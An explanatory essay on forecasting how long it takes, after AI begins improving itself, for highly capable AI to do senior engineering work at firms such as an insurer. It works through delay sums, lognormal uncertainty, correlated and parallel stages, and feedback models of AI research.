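# Estimating the delays between recursive self-improvement and AI that does senior-level work in companies

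## What a delay calculation measures

A delay calculation takes an assumed start date for recursive self-improvement (RSI) and estimates from it when a particular kind of work will change. RSI is the process in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. It was a thought experiment for decades, but *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems as an increasingly integral part of research at the leading AI companies. People in the field disagree about whether full automation of that research will follow.

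A delay calculation estimates when a particular job will change if AI begins to improve itself in year T. An insurance company needs such an estimate to decide how many graduate programmers to hire, and the graduates need it too. A labour ministry needs estimates for many occupations at once. Knowing T is not enough, because a system inside a laboratory is a long way from one that does the insurer's programming. *When AI builds itself*, an essay from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warns that recursive self-improvement could arrive before most institutions are ready, but grants that recursive improvement alone "does not suggest an immediate change in how industrial production occurs".

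### Choosing the starting date

Writers use the term RSI for very different amounts of automation. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines it broadly as a process in which AI helps with its own research and development and each improved system helps more than the last, with fully autonomous improvement as a special case. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) require systems that automate all or nearly all of AI research and development. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor autonomously.

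These definitions mark points on one range, and Anthropic's account of its own work follows that range. At first people wrote all the code, then chatbots supplied snippets, then agents wrote whole files, and now agents run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. The last stage, in which agents build and train the next model themselves, has no date. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) also orders systems by how far they close the loop, and it distinguishes bounded self-refinement from open-ended RSI. The distinction matters because a chatbot that corrects its own draft before answering does not improve the next model, so the delay should not be counted from that point.

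RSI covers the whole range, and full RSI is the end where no human takes part. RSI onset is the date when AI research crosses a stated threshold in that range.

The date when recursive self-improvement (RSI) begins can shift by years depending on the threshold. If it begins when AI writes most of a laboratory's production code, it has already begun at Anthropic, which says Claude wrote more than 80% of its merged code in May 2026. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took a similarly loose view in September 2026, when he said RSI was already "starting to happen", though not yet in fully autonomous form. Stricter thresholds give later dates. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses one called the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human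 software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gives median dates from two of its forecasters, mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Figures that the AI Futures Project published in August 2026 allow a cleaner comparison because they all come from one person, Daniel Kokotajlo. He estimated that AI was making programmers at the leading companies about twice as fast, that the Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of about 20 times, and that the speed-up minus one was doubling every five months. To reach the Automated Coder, the speed-up minus one must rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months if the doubling time holds. Two people who accept all these numbers could still date RSI onset nearly two years apart if one dates it from when AI doubles coding speed and the other from the Automated Coder.

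The forecasts are also unstable. By November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave 2027 as the likely year for a broader milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. This milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Its date is now earlier than the one given for the narrower milestone in April. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), however, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

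The 2027 date also assumes that nobody deliberately slows the work down by much. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation with speed limits to prevent full RSI. If such limits held, there would be no date for full RSI from which to calculate a delay, but a delay could still be calculated from a looser threshold.

Another approach dates the onset of self-amplifying improvement by how the process behaves rather than by how much of the work AI does. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), it begins when gains in research capability reproduce across development cycles faster than the remaining research problems get harder. The paper expresses this as a reproduction number, R. In a simplified version, one unit of improvement leads to R further units in the next cycle, R² in the one after, and so on. The total is 1 + R + R² + …, which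 approaches 1/(1 − R) when R is below 1. With R = 0.5, each cycle adds half as much as the last, and the total approaches twice the original gain. When R is above 1, each cycle adds more than the last.

This threshold comes closest to the reason people care about RSI, but it is very hard to date. The same paper concedes that current evaluations do not identify how an improvement in AI research capability affects the productivity of later AI development. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) has a related complaint about forecasts, namely that they extrapolate trends that are easy to measure and not how close AI is to doing AI research. (O\*NET is the US government's database of occupations and their tasks, and Epoch AI, a research institute, wants something like it for AI research.)

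A delay calculation can use any of these thresholds as long as the next term starts from the same one. The earlier the onset, the more progress remains before a highly capable system exists. Adding a short interval from one source (a model that begins once AI has fully automated research) to an early date from another ("AI already writes most of the code") can give a result that is years too early, even if both sources are right.

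### The four delays and their sum

The capability delay runs from RSI onset to the first highly capable system inside a laboratory, meaning a system that could do most cognitive work at expert level if someone gave it the access and context it needed. The release delay is the time from that system's existence until outside firms can use it. The adoption delay then lasts until a stated share of firms use it in production, that is, for work they depend on and not in a trial. The proficiency delay is the time from a firm's first production use in a given role until the system performs that role at senior level. The basic sum is:

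impact date = RSI onset + capability delay + release delay + adoption delay + proficiency delay

Other writers have split the path in similar ways. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) separates AI methods, applications and adoption, and holds that the three move on different timescales. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability exists, when it is deployed in widely used products or workflows, and when it begins to have measurable effects on society. The four-part version divides the middle of the path into more stages because different people control them. A laboratory decides when to release a system, but an insurer decides when to buy it and then has to make it useful.

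A single announcement can affect more than one term. Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). That wait lengthens the capability delay. Holding a finished model back from customers would lengthen the release delay and might not affect research inside the laboratory.

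This example for one role, software engineer at an ordinary insurer, uses purely illustrative numbers and assumes that RSI onset is at the start of 2028. A capability delay of 1 year puts a highly capable system in a laboratory at the start of 2029, and a release delay of half a year brings it to market in mid-2029. If half of all insurers have it in production 3 years after release, that date is mid-2032. The insurer that brings the share to half needs 2 more years before the system works at the level of its senior engineers, so the impact date is mid-2034.

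In this example, 5 of the 6.5 years come after release. Halving the capability delay would bring the impact date forward by six months, and halving the adoption delay would bring it forward by eighteen. Real delays may have different proportions, and a serious calculation would use a probability distribution for each delay instead of one number. Adding the delays is also valid only if each one begins when the previous one ends. An insurer that has spent years working with weaker models may have made many of the necessary changes before the highly capable system goes on sale.

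### What senior-level performance requires

Anthropic describes how its employees' work changes with experience. A new engineer gets a task that someone else has specified, such as fixing a broken export button. A more experienced engineer gets a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and designs the approach. The most senior people decide which problems deserve attention, and therefore what the team should build next quarter. Anthropic says Claude can now work out how to solve an underspecified engineering problem itself, but that large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to choose.

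At the insurer, the senior engineer differs from the junior one partly in judgement and partly in local knowledge. The junior engineer repairs the export button, but the senior one knows three things that aren't in the ticket: a regional office still depends on the old file format, nobody should touch the claims system in the last week of the quarter, and the real fault lies in a contract with a supplier. Senior-level performance means doing the role's whole job, including the parts that require judgement and unstated context, as reliably as its experienced staff.

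Filling a senior role is a much higher bar than succeeding at separate tasks because it requires sustained reliability. Suppose a role involves 20 consequential decisions a month and a system gets each one right 95% of the time. If errors are independent and nobody catches them, the chance of a month without a serious mistake is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At 99% per decision, it is about 82%. A firm could sensibly hand over most of the tasks at 95% and still keep a senior engineer to answer for the result.

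Some evidence suggests this gap exists in practice. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* notes that GPT-5.2 reached parity with industry experts on GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations, while the economic effects of AI remained muted. Muted effects alone are weak evidence about proficiency, since slow adoption would also produce them. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter time horizons than the benchmark charts do.

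The length of the proficiency delay depends largely on its cause. By definition, a highly capable system already has the general ability, but it still needs access, local context and the firm's willingness to rely on it. If the main obstacle is learning how the insurer works, a good enough system might read the archive, question the staff and be ready in weeks. Sarma and colleagues similarly suggest that sufficiently capable systems could help speed up their own deployment. But more intelligence will not shorten the wait by much if the firm wants to watch the system through two annual renewals before trusting it with pricing code.

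### Three end points that people confuse

The question "When will AI change software engineering?" has different answers for one firm, for most firms and for the national economy. An insurer that puts the system into production on the day of release has an adoption delay of zero, so with the illustrative numbers above its engineering role changes in mid-2031. With the same numbers, the role has changed in half of all insurers by mid-2034, three years later.

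The threshold for "most firms" can be half of all insurers or the insurers that employ half of all engineers. Large companies may not adopt at the same pace as small ones, so this choice can change the estimated delay. Someone worried about jobs should weight firms by employment.

The basic calculation does not cover the time until national output visibly changes. Here Anthropic appeals to Amdahl's law, a result from computing about speeding up one part of a process. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. If a role makes up 2% of all the work in an economy and AI makes that part almost instantaneous, the whole speeds up by only about 2%. Spread over ten years of adoption, that is about 0.2% a year, which would be hard to detect in national accounts even though the role itself had changed completely.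 Cheaper software might lead other industries to reorganise, which could make the eventual effect much larger, but reorganising also takes time. Anthropic met a small version of this problem when its engineers began to produce more code with Claude and human review of that code became the new bottleneck.

Much of the public disagreement about timing comes from mixing these end points. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI researchers typically forecast when a capability will exist, while economists typically forecast when the economy will change. In their example, a researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be correct.

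### Which evidence bears on which delay

No single body of evidence covers every step from an AI lab's research to AI doing a senior engineer's job, so a delay calculation has to take each term from a different source.

| Term | Evidence that can inform it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| RSI onset | Laboratory records of how much research AI does; forecasts of research automation | Sources use different thresholds |
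| Capability delay | Formal models of research feedback; gaps between forecast milestones | Nobody has yet observed the process being modelled |
| Release delay | Dates of internal use and public release; announced waits | Past models were less capable, so caution may grow |
| Adoption delay | History of earlier technologies; economic models; surveys of firms | Software reaches firms faster than machinery did |
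| Proficiency delay | Tests against experienced staff; company records of output and of employment by seniority | Tests leave out much of the local context |

A benchmark score belongs mainly in the capability row. It provides little evidence of how soon an insurer will sign a contract, and only some evidence of whether the system could then replace a senior engineer's judgement. Surveys of AI use can show that firms have bought a tool, but not how much of anyone's job it does.

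All the company evidence so far for the adoption and proficiency rows comes from systems weaker than the highly capable one in the calculation, and better data collection will not fix this soon. That evidence may overstate the delays, because a better system should need less supervision and less rebuilding of the work around it. But firms have probably started with the tasks that were easiest to hand over, which would make the remaining work look easier than it is.

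## How to add uncertain delays

The insurer in the worked example reaches senior-level AI engineering in mid-2034 because its four delays (1, 0.5, 3 and 2 years) add up to 6.5 years. Nobody knows the delays that precisely. Replacing each number with a range makes the estimated date less certain and also later, even if the best guess for every stage stays the same.

Construction planners routinely account for uncertain delays. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal projects, gives the example of building a house in *Schedule Risk Analysis with Three-Point Duration Estimates*. With one duration per task, the schedule ends on 10 February. GAO then gives each task a minimum, a most likely and a maximum duration. A computer draws a duration for every task, calculates the finish date and repeats this thousands of times. The expected finish date becomes 25 February,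 and the chance of finishing by 10 February is about 7%.

### Why medians do not add

Delays have a long right tail. An adoption programme that should take 3 years cannot finish more than 3 years early, but it can easily run 6 years late. Many causes of delay also multiply rather than add. For example, an understaffed firm takes longer over every step. The AI Futures Project gave a further reason for AI forecasts in reply to a reader, which is that computing power and the research workforce grow more slowly in later years, so late dates spread over more years.

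A long tail in each stage's delay can push the median total well above the sum of the medians. Suppose a stage takes 1 year with probability 60% and 5 years with probability 40%, so its median is 1 year and its mean is 2.6. If two such stages run in a row and are independent, they take 2 years with probability 36%, 6 years with probability 48% and 10 years with probability 16%. The median total is therefore 6 years, three times the sum of the medians, while the mean total is 5.2 years, the sum of the means. Unlike means, which always add, medians generally do not add unless the delays move together perfectly.

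The lognormal is the usual distribution for a quantity of this kind. *A Note on a Sum of Lognormals* (2016) defines a positive quantity as lognormal if its logarithm follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). Its two parameters are the median and sigma (σ), the standard deviation of the logarithm. With σ = 0.8, the delay has an 80% chance of being within a factor of 2.8 of the median, so an adoption delay with a median of 3 years has a 10th to 90th percentile range of 1.1 to 8.4 years. The mean is the median times e^(σ²/2), here 1.38, so the mean adoption delay is 4.1 years.

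*Bayesian-Monte Carlo Schedule Updating for Construction Digital Twins* (2026) uses lognormal distributions for the durations of construction tasks because durations cannot be negative and tend to have long right tails. These properties make the lognormal a convenient choice, but real adoption delays could follow a different distribution.

Sigma is harder to choose than the shape. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when AI will do all the coding at a leading AI company. It splits the last stretch before that point into several gaps and gives an 80% range for most of them. The median of a lognormal is the square root of the product of the range's two ends, so Lifland's range of 0.8 to 45 months for learning to work without outside feedback has a median of 6 months. His ranges for six of the gaps imply sigmas from about 0.8 to 1.6. The sigma of 0.8 in this example is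 therefore at the confident end of what one forecaster in this field has used.

There are reasons to widen the range. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) lists optimism and overconfidence among planners' main errors, which would make their stated medians too short and their ranges too narrow. For very large projects, it ranks deliberate misrepresentation above both, so a vendor's estimate of how quickly its customers will benefit deserves some suspicion.

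But corrections can overshoot. GAO's *Conducting a Schedule Risk Analysis* describes a hospital project in Las Vegas with a required finish date of 29 August 2011. GAO interviewed 14 experts, put 20 risks into a simulation and got a median finish date of 1 March 2012. The owner accepted the building on 14 December 2011, which was well after the required date but between the 5th and 10th percentiles of the simulated dates. GAO assumed that managers would take no further steps to reduce the risks, which may explain part of the miss.

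### The worked example with ranges

Give the insurer's four delays medians of 1, 0.5, 3 and 2 years, each lognormal with σ = 0.8, and assume for now that they are independent. No exact formula exists for the distribution of their sum. The standard shortcut, the Fenton-Wilkinson approximation, finds the single lognormal that has the same mean and variance as the sum:

1. The mean total is 1.377 × 6.5 = 8.95 years.
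2. The variance of each delay is its median squared times e^(σ²)(e^(σ²) − 1), or 1.70. Independent variances add, so the total variance is 1.70 × (1² + 0.5² + 3² + 2²) = 24.2.
3. The sigma of the total is √ln(1 + 24.2/8.95²) = 0.514.
4. The median total is 8.95/e^(0.514²/2) = 7.8 years.
5. The 10th and 90th percentiles are the median divided and multiplied by e^(1.28 × 0.514) = 1.93, which gives about 4 and 15 years.

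If RSI starts at the beginning of 2028, the median impact date moves from mid-2034 to late 2035, with a range from early 2032 to early 2043. There is only about a 36% chance that the original 6.5 years is enough.

*Approximating the Sum of Correlated Lognormals* (2015) reports that the shortcut works well in the centre of the distribution but has no practical adjustment for the low end. *Exponential Family Techniques for the Lognormal Left Tail* (2014) warns of inaccuracy when the spread is wide or there are few terms, and here there are only four. One check is to match the skewness of the sum as well, using a lognormal shifted to the right. That gives a median of 7.7 years and a range of 4.5 to 14.8, so the median stays about the same and the low end is uncertain by about half a year. A simulation avoids the approximation by drawing the four delays, adding them, repeating this 10,000 times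 and sorting the results.

By the same arithmetic, adoption contributes 63% of the variance, proficiency 28%, capability 7% and release 2%. With these inputs, even knowing the capability delay exactly would barely narrow the range. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) find a similar pattern in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Experts disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they have different beliefs about what highly capable systems would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about the pace of AI progress.

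### Delays that move together

The delays are unlikely to be independent. GAO gives the example of a project whose design, fabrication and testing all depend on how mature a technology is. If the technology is less mature than planners assumed, all three run late. For the insurer, the shared cause could be reliability. If highly capable systems still make rare and expensive errors, the laboratory spends longer testing them before release, insurers put off buying them, and the insurers' engineers keep checking the output.

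In the extreme case, the four delays are perfectly correlated, so a run at the 90th percentile for one is at the 90th percentile for all. Each percentile of the total is then the sum of the four delays at that percentile. The median total is 6.5 years, and the range is about 2.3 to 18 years. The mean is still 8.95 years. Correlation lowers the median by more than a year and makes both very short and very long totals more likely.

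The median shifts much less in GAO's house-building example than in the insurer's case, because the insurer's delays have much longer tails than the times for building tasks such as putting up drywall. Adding a 90% correlation between related trades moves the house's median finish one day earlier, from 25 to 24 February, and its 80th percentile five days later, from 4 to 9 March.

Lifland and Jurkovic use a correlation of 0.7, reasoning that if one capability is difficult to achieve, the others probably are too. Applying the same correlation to the insurer's delays gives a median of about 6.9 years and a range of about 2.8 to 17 years. There is no good evidence for 0.7 in particular. GAO says that data on correlation often do not exist and that analysts fall back on expert judgement.

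Leaving out correlation understates the uncertainty more as the number of stages grows. NAOCON's *An Overview of Correlation* explains that the spread of a total shrinks in proportion to 1/√n when an analyst splits it into n independent parts. Splitting the insurer's 6.5 years into 26 independent steps, each with a median of a quarter of a year and σ = 0.8, narrows the range from 4–15 years to about 7–11, even though the analyst has learned nothing new about insurers.

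Analysts can also model the shared cause directly. In GAO's *Schedule Risk Analysis with Risk Drivers*, each risk has a probability and a factor that multiplies the duration of every task it affects. For the house, there is a 30% chance that inspectors are unavailable, which makes the affected tasks take 1.25 to 2 times as long. For the insurer, one such risk could be a serious AI accident that has a 30% chance of happening and lengthens release, adoption and proficiency by half. In the runs where it happens, the sum of the medians rises from 6.5 to 9.25 years. This method correlates the delays without anyone having to guess a coefficient, and people can debate how likely the accident is and how much delay it would cause.

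The starting date may also be correlated with the delays. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), early automation of AI research tends to be followed by fast progress, partly because some of the same parameters govern both. One measure of fast progress is that each doubling of AI's effect on research speed takes less than 0.7 times as long as the one before. This happens in 17% of all runs, but in 35% of the runs in which AI outperforms the best human coders by 2027. Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, is not sure the correlation runs in this direction. He suggests that if automation comes late, companies will have so much computing power by then that progress could be extremely fast. The model's correlation widens the range of impact dates because early starts tend to come with short capability delays, whereas under Kokotajlo's alternative a shorter delay would partly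 offset a late start.

### Stages that overlap

An error in a model's structure can matter more than an error in one of its ranges. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), one of the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter controls whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier. For the insurer, the main structural question is how far the stages overlap.

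Project planners replace the simple sum with the critical path, the chain of dependent tasks that determines the finish date. Expected durations add along this path, and so do variances if the tasks are independent, according to eCampusOntario's *Advanced Scheduling Techniques*. *Deduction of the Bromilow's time-cost model* (2024) gives the path's length as proportional to N^(1−α), where N is the number of tasks and α is 0 for a pure chain and approaches 1 when almost all tasks run at once. If the constant of proportionality is 1, a project of 100 tasks has a critical path of 100 tasks at α = 0 and 10 at α = 0.5.

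Adoption and proficiency could overlap in this way. Imagine that a software vendor spends the first years after release teaching the system insurance engineering at a few early customers, while the rest of the industry is still deciding whether to buy. The impact date for the typical insurer then depends on whichever finishes later:

time to impact = capability delay + release delay + max(adoption delay, proficiency delay)

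With single numbers, the total is 1 + 0.5 + 3 = 4.5 years. With distributions, the total is longer because either branch can finish last. The branches have medians of 3 and 2 years, but the median time until both finish is 3.9 years. The proficiency branch finishes last in more than a third of cases.

Planners call this merge bias. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* shows how quickly it grows: if parallel paths each have a 60% chance of finishing on time, two paths both do so in 36% of cases, and three all do so in 22%. This is why GAO advises against watching only the path that looks longest at the outset. Vazquez, Pozzana and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *Activity networks determine project performance*, which found that delays spread through the whole network of tasks in 77 projects with combined budgets of more than $10 billion.

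The table recalculates the insurer's example under several assumptions, using the same medians and sigma throughout.

| Structure | Total from single numbers (years) | Median (years) | 10th to 90th percentile (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four stages in sequence, independent | 6.5 | 7.8 | 4–15 |
| Four stages in sequence, correlation 0.7 | 6.5 | 6.9 | 2.8–17 |
| Four stages in sequence, moving together perfectly | 6.5 | 6.5 | 2.3–18 |
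| Adoption and proficiency side by side, independent | 4.5 | 6.0 | 3–12 |
| No proficiency delay, other stages independent | 4.5 | 5.1 | 2.4–11 |

If adoption and proficiency happen in parallel, the median delay is almost two years shorter. Point estimates would give a larger reduction because they leave out merge bias.

A single stage can also contain merges. GAO warns that a summary schedule, which rolls many tasks into a few long ones, may conceal the points where paths meet, and a calculation with only four stages carries the same risk. An insurer's adoption might require a contract, a security review and access to old data, all running at once. If each takes a median of 3 years with σ = 0.8 and they are independent, the last one finishes after a median of 5.8 years. This problem doesn't arise if the 3-year figure comes from records of how long whole adoptions took, since those records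 already include the wait for the slowest task.

### Learning, preparation and feedback

The last row of the table covers the case where the system reaches senior level before most insurers adopt it. This is plausible because laboratories will keep improving their systems during a long adoption period. An insurer that buys three years after release gets a better product than one that buys on the first day, and that product may need no further time to reach senior level. Late adopters may therefore have shorter proficiency delays, which would make the adoption and proficiency delays negatively correlated.

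Some of the learning, however, may be possible only through deployment. A vendor can teach a system how insurance software generally works, but the system has to learn at this insurer that a regional office depends on an old file format. It helps to split the proficiency delay into general learning, which can run alongside adoption, and local learning, which cannot start until the insurer deploys the system. If these take 1.5 and 0.5 of the 2 years, the single-number total is 1 + 0.5 + max(3, 1.5) + 0.5 = 5 years. The more the role depends on local knowledge, the closer the total gets to the original sum.

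Preparation with earlier systems shortens the total delay. Suppose two of the three adoption years go on work that does not need the highly capable system, such as sorting out access rights and writing audit rules. If the insurer starts this work at RSI onset, it finishes at year 2, half a year after release. One more year brings the system to production at year 3 instead of year 4.5, and the two years of proficiency end at year 5. If the insurer starts at least six months before onset, this preparation is finished by release and the total falls to 4.5 years.

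How much time early preparation saves depends on whether it still suits the AI that arrives later. Rules written for a weak coding assistant might require a person to approve every change, and the insurer would then have to undo them for a more capable AI.

AI may also speed up its own adoption by writing the integration code or moving old records into a usable format. Lifland and Jurkovic handle a similar problem in AI research by stating the remaining work in months at the 2024 pace, then letting the pace rise as the work gets done. If the insurer has 3 years of adoption work at the starting pace, and the pace rises exponentially with the amount of work done, from 1 to 4 times the starting pace, adoption takes 3 × (1 − 1/4)/ln 4 ≈ 1.6 years. But if one of those 3 years is a wait for a contract to expire, only the other two speed up, and adoption takes about 2.1 years.

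Small errors in this step can shift a forecast by months. Lifland and Jurkovic later found that their code had interpolated the wrong quantity. In their example, where the speed-up rises from 1.1 to 8.5, the halfway value should have been 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. The bug made the model overestimate the help from early AI systems and moved its median date by about nine months.

Later stages can also affect earlier ones. RAND models competition between blocs of countries in which AI capability, real-world deployment and reinvestment reinforce one another. Within one industry, this means that revenue from early adopters could pay for the research that produces the highly capable system. Adding up the delays once, in order, cannot represent that loop, but it can be represented in a simulation that updates every stage each month.

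### Obstacles counted twice

Unreliability can lengthen three of the insurer's delays, and a forecaster can easily count it three times. The forecaster might add six months to the release delay for extra testing, a year to the adoption delay because firms are nervous about errors, and another year to the proficiency delay while engineers check the output. Those may be three separate waits, but if the laboratory's six months of testing fix most of the errors, the forecaster should remove much of the time added to the adoption and proficiency delays.

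Lifland and Jurkovic guard against this by making each milestone strictly harder than the last, which keeps the intervals positive. They also shrink gaps that overlap with earlier ones. Lifland estimated a median of only 1.4 months for the step to handling several interacting projects, because he expected a system that had passed the earlier milestones to already have most of the necessary skills.

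A delay calculation that estimates the capability delay from public models and then adds a separate release delay counts the release time twice, because the first estimate already ends at release. The two forecasters also used test results from publicly released models, but they wanted the date when a capability would exist inside a company, so they subtracted the gap between internal and public systems, with an 80% range of 0.25 to 6 months.

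An analyst can also count a shared risk twice. GAO notes that people who give a worst-case duration may already have several risks in mind. If insurers' worst-case answers allow for a serious AI accident, adding the accident as a separate risk double-counts it.

### Stages that never finish

Some stages might never finish, and a lognormal delay cannot represent this because it is always finite. Research could stall short of a highly capable system, a government could forbid its release, or insurers could decide that a person must always be responsible for pricing code. GAO's simulations represent such possibilities with branches that occur in only some runs.

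Small chances of failure at each stage have a large effect on the upper end of the range. Suppose each of the insurer's four stages has an independent 5% chance of never finishing. The probability that all four finish is 0.95⁴, or 81%. In the other 19% of cases the change never happens, so the total has no finite mean or 90th percentile. The median total rises from 7.8 to about 9 years, and the 80th percentile is about 23 years.

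Some published forecasts include the possibility that a stage never finishes. In December 2025 Kokotajlo gave a 6% chance that artificial general intelligence would not exist even in 2050. A stage that takes no time also needs its own probability. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) gave a 15% chance that the first AI to surpass the best human coders would already match the best human researchers, and used a lognormal for the remaining 85%. For the last step to superintelligence, its 80% range for how long human researchers would need without AI's help ran from 2.4 to 1,000,000 years. A delay near the upper end of that range is, in practice, the same as a stage that never finishes.

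When a stage may never finish, the probability of change by a given date is more useful than an average delay. If the four delays are independent and every stage eventually finishes, the insurer's engineering role has about a 69% chance of changing within ten years of RSI onset. If each stage has a 5% chance of never finishing, that falls to about 56%.

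## Models of the time from automated AI research to a highly capable system

The insurer's calculation assumed a capability delay of one year, purely as an illustration. No laboratory has yet fully automated its research, so forecasters must rely on models rather than past cases. In nearly all of these models, better AI does more research, and that research produces better AI. The models differ on how strong this loop is and what could weaken it.

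### The feedback equation

The loop is simplest when computing power (compute) stays fixed and only software improves. Davidson and Houlden (2025) study this case in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, written for the research organisation Forethought. They define software as every source of AI progress except additional compute, including algorithms, training data and the tools around a model. They count software quality as doubled when an improvement is worth as much as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips.

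Call software quality S. The returns to research, r, are the number of times S doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. To double S once, total effort must therefore grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), and each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. While people do the research, the time this takes depends on hiring. Once AI does it, the research workforce grows with S, so twice the software quality means twice the effort per month. Each doubling then takes

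2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. Written as a growth rate, S grows at k × S^(1 − 1/r), where k is a constant that sets the starting speed. At r = 1 the extra difficulty and the extra labour cancel out and every doubling takes equally long. Progress accelerates if r is higher and slows down if it is lower.

Suppose the first doubling takes one month. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last, and eight doublings take 1 + 0.89 + 0.79 + … ≈ 5.5 months. At r = 0.7, each takes 1.35 times as long as the last, and eight take about 28 months. At r = 1.2, the formula also implies that infinitely many doublings would fit into 9.2 months. This is impossible, so the formula can only hold while software is far from its physical limits.

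The formula also assumes that doubling the workforce doubles the pace of progress. In practice the gain is smaller, because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts and wait for the same chips. Davidson and Houlden account for this with a second parameter, p, the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the workforce doubles overnight. Each doubling then takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. Their median for p is 0.3, so doubling the workforce speeds up progress by only 23%. The table gives the time for eight doublings when the first takes a month, for values of r from the bottom to the top of their range.

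| Returns to research (r) | No penalty for parallel work (p = 1) | Forethought's median (p = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 187 years | 30 months |
| 0.7 | 28 months | 11 months |
| 1.0 | 8 months | 8 months |
| 1.2 | 5.5 months | 7.1 months |
| 3.6 | 2.5 months | 5.0 months |

When p is low, r matters much less over a short period, because extra AI labour changes the pace only a little in either direction. The length of the first doubling matters more, because every number in the table is proportional to it.

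### Forethought's model

Tom Davidson built an earlier model in 2023, usually called the compute-centric model. According to the AI Futures Project, he estimated how much compute it would take to train human-level AI by comparison with the human brain, and split AI research into many tasks. He then estimated the gap in effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) between AI that could do 20% of those tasks and AI that could do all of them. If effective compute kept growing about tenfold a year, its recent rate, a thousandfold gap would take about three years to cross, or less if partly automated research sped up progress. Compute and algorithms both advanced faster than Davidson had assumed, and updating the inputs moved his forecast of human-level AI about a decade earlier. The model's main contribution is its treatment of partial automation, which the 2025 Forethought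 model doesn't cover because it starts only after full automation.

Davidson and Houlden begin with an AI that can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They estimate that this speeds up software progress 8-fold, with a range from 2 to 32. In their units, software has recently doubled about every three months, so at the median speed-up the first doubling takes about 11 days.

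Their estimate of r starts from Epoch AI's analysis of computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. They raise this to 2.8 because more efficient training also allows more capable models, and then to 4 to include improvements made after training. They lower it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get ever larger hardware to design new algorithms for. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 because returns worsen as the field matures. Every step involves some guesswork, and slightly larger deductions would have put r below 1. With their range of 0.4 to 3.6, the chance that progress accelerates at all is about 60%.

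The model also caps software improvement after full automation at a guessed 6 to 16 factors of ten, and r falls steadily to zero as software approaches that limit. Simulations with all these ranges give about a 60% chance that software alone packs at least three years of AI progress at recent rates into one year, and about a 20% chance that it packs in ten years of progress.

A year of progress here means overall progress, half of which has recently come from software, so it equals eight software doublings. With every parameter at its median, one year's worth takes a little under 3 months and three years' worth takes about 10 months. The paper does not specify how far a highly capable system is from an automated AI researcher. If the distance is one to three years of progress, the capability delay from full automation is 3 to 10 months. With a weaker start, such as an initial speed-up of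 2 and r = 0.7, one year's worth takes about 17 months, which is longer than it takes today with growing compute.

### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project's model covers a longer period, beginning with the Automated Coder. The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes human researchers obsolete. A later milestone is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is the closest match to a highly capable system, although it sets a higher standard. The final milestone is superintelligence, an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional at virtually all cognitive tasks.

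In the model, progress after coding is automated depends mainly on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. A laboratory can then write the code for almost any experiment, but it doesn't have enough chips to run them all. Faster coding therefore helps less and less, while choosing better experiments produces more progress with the same chips. In August 2026 Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, estimated that the best researcher's experiments were about four times as valuable as the median researcher's.

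Whether this loop accelerates depends on whether AI's taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find. With the median parameters in December 2025, taste did not improve fast enough, and each doubling of AI's effect on research speed would take 20% longer than the last if taste were the only thing improving. In the simple formula, that ratio corresponds to an r of about 0.8, although the two models double different quantities. Doublings got faster in 38% of simulations. Some runs went from the Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence within months, while in others the loop slowed until further progress had to wait for more compute. Unlike Forethought, the AI Futures Project lets compute keep growing, so a weak loop delays the later milestones without stopping progress.

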